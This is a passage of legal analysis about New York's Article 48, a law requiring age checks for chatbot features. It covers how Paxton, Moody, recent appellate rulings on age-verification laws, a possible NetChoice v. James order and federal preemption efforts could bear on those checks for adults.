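The most useful precedent for New York on checking adults' ages is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the June 2025 Supreme Court decision upholding Texas's age checks on pornography sites. The Texas law covers commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that requiring adults to verify their age did not violate the First Amendment, because shielding children from sexually explicit content is important, according to NHPR's *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect* (2025).

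The Court reasoned that minors have no right to receive material that is obscene for their age, so a state may keep it from them even though adults are entitled to see it. The Court thought this power must include asking for proof of age, since the restriction would otherwise do little. It concluded that adults had no right to avoid the check and that the burden on them was incidental, so it applied intermediate scrutiny.

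Of the twelve restricted features, sexually explicit material is the closest match to what the Texas law covers. An operator that offers explicit role-play would struggle to justify a lighter rule than the one for pornography sites. But the Texas law excludes material with serious literary, scientific or other value for minors, while Article 48 borrows a definition of sexually explicit conduct that has no such exception. A frank answer to a 16-year-old's question about contraception would clearly be lawful in Texas, but its legality could be in doubt under New York's clause.

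*Paxton* gives less support to the clause on suicide, self-harm and drugs, though the dangers it addresses are equally serious. The Court has not held that states may withhold all speech about those subjects from minors, and in *Brown*, a case on video games, it refused to treat violence like sexual material. New York might do better to argue that nobody has a right to receive help obtaining illegal drugs. That argument would support the ban on facilitating drug abuse, but not necessarily the ban on endorsing it.

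*Paxton* gives little direct support to age checks for memory, flattery, personal opinions or human characters. The Court started from the premise that minors had no right to the speech at issue, but a 16-year-old may hear flattery from a relative, read opinions in a newspaper and read novels with human characters. Unless New York can show that these things are different when a chatbot produces them, it would have to persuade judges that a state may also check adults' ages to control speech that minors normally have a right to receive.

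Mississippi has already tried a similar extension, with a law that makes everyone verify their age before using common social media sites, including Facebook and Nextdoor. The state argued that the law needed to meet only intermediate scrutiny and did so, because the checks put "a guardrail in place before minors are exposed to predators" (Howe, 2025, *Mississippi urges court to uphold restrictions on children’s access to social media*). The Supreme Court let the law operate without deciding whether that argument was right.

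### *Moody* and the arrangement of content

NetChoice can rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws limiting how platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court said a platform can express itself by choosing and arranging other people's posts, much as a newspaper does when it picks letters to print. NetChoice can argue that New York interferes with this choice by telling platforms to show posts in a different order.

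However, the Court in *Moody* sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not considered the full range of ways the laws might apply. The ruling makes a facial challenge, which attacks a whole law instead of one use of it, slower and harder. In June 2026 the Florida judge who first blocked the state's law five years earlier refused to decide the case for either side without a trial, according to Masnick and Gellis.

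The Court also left an important gap by saying in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online. Techyes noted that the ruling might pose a problem for New York's Act. An app that shows someone more dieting videos only because they watched the last one to the end fits the footnote's description well. If the app also demotes videos the company considers dangerous, that is closer to editing. Large platforms generally do both, so each side can describe the same feed in the way that helps its case.

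New York can add that it isn't choosing which posts people see. The privacy group EPIC argues that rules on design features that don't depend on content raise fewer First Amendment concerns than rules on what users may read. MediaPost's *Tech Group Presses To Block Calif. Restrictions On Social Media Feeds* reports that California will impose a similar age condition on feeds from 2027. Judge Davila's refusal in August 2026 to block that state's feed limits is therefore useful to James, although it does not bind a judge in New York.

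*Moody* fits chatbots less well than feeds, because a chatbot writes its own replies instead of arranging other people's posts. Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody* led the *Garcia* judge to doubt whether chatbot output is speech.

### What appeals courts have decided since 2025

Appeals courts have recently been fairly willing to let states enforce laws of this kind, but several of the decisions only settle what happens while a case continues. The Fifth Circuit let Mississippi's law take effect in July 2025 without giving an explanation. The Eleventh Circuit let Florida's law take effect that November, by two votes to one. AEI's *Restricting Minors Access to Social Media* describes both decisions as stays pending appeal, so neither was a final ruling on whether the law was constitutional.

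In the Florida case, Judge Elizabeth Branch stressed that the law barred children only from creating accounts on platforms with addictive features, not from social media altogether. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, calling the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face" and pointing out that adults would need age checks to hold accounts on those platforms, as WUSF (2025) reported. Harper's objection is closer to Rosenbaum's view than to Branch's. New York could use Branch's point about features to defend Article 48, since Article 48 doesn't stop anyone from using a chatbot.

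A Texas law on app stores is an even better test of how much a state can require of adults. It makes stores check the age of mobile users, for ordinary apps as well as those with sexual content. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit said Texas would probably win (Bloomberg Government, *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says*, 2026). On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene (Chung, *Supreme Court Won't Block Texas App Store Age Verification Law*, 2026). If the Fifth Circuit is right, a state can make adults prove their age before downloading even a weather app, and New York's condition for a chatbot's memory would seem modest by comparison. But the case continues, and the Supreme Court may still disagree.

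The Ninth Circuit was more cautious in March 2026, when it partly reversed an order blocking a California child-safety law. According to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026), it did so because NetChoice had not shown that it would probably defeat the requirement to estimate users' ages. The judges limited that conclusion to the evidence in front of them. A challenger with better figures on how many adults fail or abandon a check might get a different ruling.

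The most detailed of these rulings was the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), in which a divided panel restored an Ohio law that requires parental consent before children under 16 can open social media accounts. Judge Eric Clay, who wrote the lead opinion, applied strict scrutiny and still upheld the law, which is unusual. He acknowledged that much of the evidence on social media and young people's mental health shows only correlation, but he thought some experiments pointed to a causal link.

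Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, objects that this falls short of the causal proof *Brown* required. Clay reasoned that *Brown* was different because Ohio was addressing the general effects of using social media, not a particular subject such as violence. New York could make the same argument about features that keep teenagers attached to a chatbot, though less easily about flattery.

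Another part of Clay's reasoning fits Article 48 badly. JURIST's *US federal appeals court restores Ohio social media restrictions for minors* reports that he thought parental consent suited the harm because the danger lay in children's unsupervised use, and that he said his opinion did not endorse censoring information about American history or medical services. Article 48 gives parents no such consent role. Judge Alice Batchelder agreed with Clay's result but wrote her own opinion, so his approach to strict scrutiny has less authority than a majority opinion would.

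Clay and Batchelder did agree that NetChoice could not assert the rights of its members' young users. Internet Cases explains that the court in the Ohio case saw a conflict between the companies' interest in keeping minors engaged and the minors' welfare. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented on this point, and Calvert says numerous other courts have let NetChoice assert users' rights. If the judge in New York agreed with Clay, the adults' claims would become more important to the case, because an adult who wants to stay anonymous doesn't obviously have that conflict with a platform.

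States have also lost in court. NetChoice has defeated similar laws in Arkansas, Louisiana and Georgia, according to CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored*. Biometric Update's *NetChoice wins in Arkansas but faces forever war against age assurance* reports that a federal judge in Arkansas blocked the law that replaced an age-check law struck down a year earlier. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit agreed that Section 230 overrides a Texas requirement to monitor and filter what minors can see, according to the Mealey's article *Split 5th Circuit Affirms 1 Injunction, Vacates Another In Social Media Law* (2026).

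Federal appeals from New York go to the Second Circuit, so the judge in *NetChoice v. James* doesn't have to follow any of these courts. Still, on balance, the decisions make a quick win for NetChoice less likely than it would have seemed in early 2025, when trial judges were blocking most such laws.

### What a NetChoice win would do to chatbots

A win for NetChoice would by itself leave the age check for chatbots in place, because Article 48 has its own ban on providing restricted features to users whose age hasn't been checked, and NetChoice hasn't asked the court to block that ban. A win could change which standard the check has to meet. Section 1804 applies the interim standard "to the extent" that the attorney general's rules are not in effect, so the standard would depend on what the court's order does to those rules.

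NetChoice may get an order that protects only its members. In its Ohio lawsuit, it did not seriously contest that any order should cover only them. The Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for everyone when a narrower order would fully protect the people who sued.

After such an order, James could still enforce the rules against platforms outside NetChoice. The more natural reading is that the rules would be in effect, so chatbot operators would have to use the methods the rules permit. On that reading, Meta, which belongs to NetChoice, could show adults a personalised feed on Instagram without any check, but its chatbot would need a method that meets the error limits written for Instagram.

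Meta could answer that "to the extent" allows the rules to be in effect for some companies and not for others. Its chatbot would then follow the interim standard, while a start-up outside NetChoice would need certified software. That seems unfair to the start-up, and the legislature probably didn't intend it, but the wording permits that reading. James could settle much of this open question through her own chatbot rules.

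Membership would then matter a great deal. The member list in the Ohio case included Amazon, Google, Meta, Snap and X, but not OpenAI. It is from the start of that case in 2024, so it may be out of date.

A broader order would probably keep the interim standard in force, because rules that nobody has to follow are hard to call "in effect". Some doubt remains, because a court order stops an official from enforcing rules but doesn't erase them. The table shows the possible results, assuming that the interim standard ends once the rules take effect.

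| What the judge does | Likely standard for chatbots from 25 January | What changes for adults |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to block the Act | The attorney general's rules | They face certified checks, possibly with only one method if it needs no ID |
| Blocks enforcement against NetChoice's members only | Probably the rules for every operator, but possibly the interim standard for members | The checks might differ from one chatbot to another |
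| Blocks the age-check rules for every platform | Probably the interim standard | They keep a choice of at least two methods, but the software needs no certification |
| Blocks only the limits on night notifications | The attorney general's rules | Nothing changes |

Adults who dislike age checks might gain little from the broader order, since anyone who wanted a chatbot to remember an illness would still need an age check.

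### How the judge's reasons could carry over

The judge's reasons could matter more for chatbots than the order. If NetChoice wins because the check takes away adults' anonymity, a chatbot operator could make much the same argument against Article 48, because the age-check methods are the same and the conversations may be more private than a feed. The operator could also cite the state's estimate that a quarter of users who reach an appeal may give up.

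A win under Section 230 would do little to help chatbot operators, because a chatbot writes its own replies. An operator could argue that the user's prompt shaped the reply, but that argument is less convincing for an unprompted compliment than for a passage the chatbot quotes from another website.

A loss for NetChoice would also be of limited use in predicting how a court would rule on Article 48. The judge might uphold the Act because adults who decline the age check can still use the platform, but Article 48 doesn't guarantee them the same access to chatbots. If NetChoice lost because it couldn't assert its users' rights, or because it challenged the whole Act at once, the ruling would have almost no bearing on chatbots.

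After *Moody*, someone challenging Article 48 would probably do better to attack separate clauses than the whole list. If they attacked all twelve features, the state could point to explicit role-play, where *Paxton* gives it a strong defence. An operator that sued only over memory or opinions would make the state defend the age check where *Paxton* is least helpful.

### Federal action against state AI laws

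Congress could override Article 48 by passing a law. President Donald Trump can't repeal it by executive order, though he can direct federal agencies to oppose it. ABC News reported that Trump has warned states not to regulate AI and that Congress had done little to regulate it by the time Hochul signed the New York law.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. To overturn Article 48, the department would have to persuade a judge that the article conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. It could argue that New York burdens commerce between states, since an operator may find it easier to change its chatbot nationwide than to identify its users in New York. The state would reply that Article 48 covers only users physically in New York.

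The same order called for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws but leave child-safety protections alone. New York could fairly argue that Article 48 is such a protection. An opponent might answer that it goes beyond child safety because it checks adults' ages and changes what adults receive if their age hasn't been checked. The exception applies only to the proposed law, so it doesn't stop the task force from suing.

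Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. A later bill would override Article 48 only if it covered chatbot features for minors and had no exception that preserved New York's rules.

Adults might still face age checks if Congress replaced New York's law with a national rule. The GUARD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would have required chatbot companies to verify the age of every user. Under a rule like that, an adult in New York would need an age check even to ask a chatbot for a recipe, not only to use its memory.
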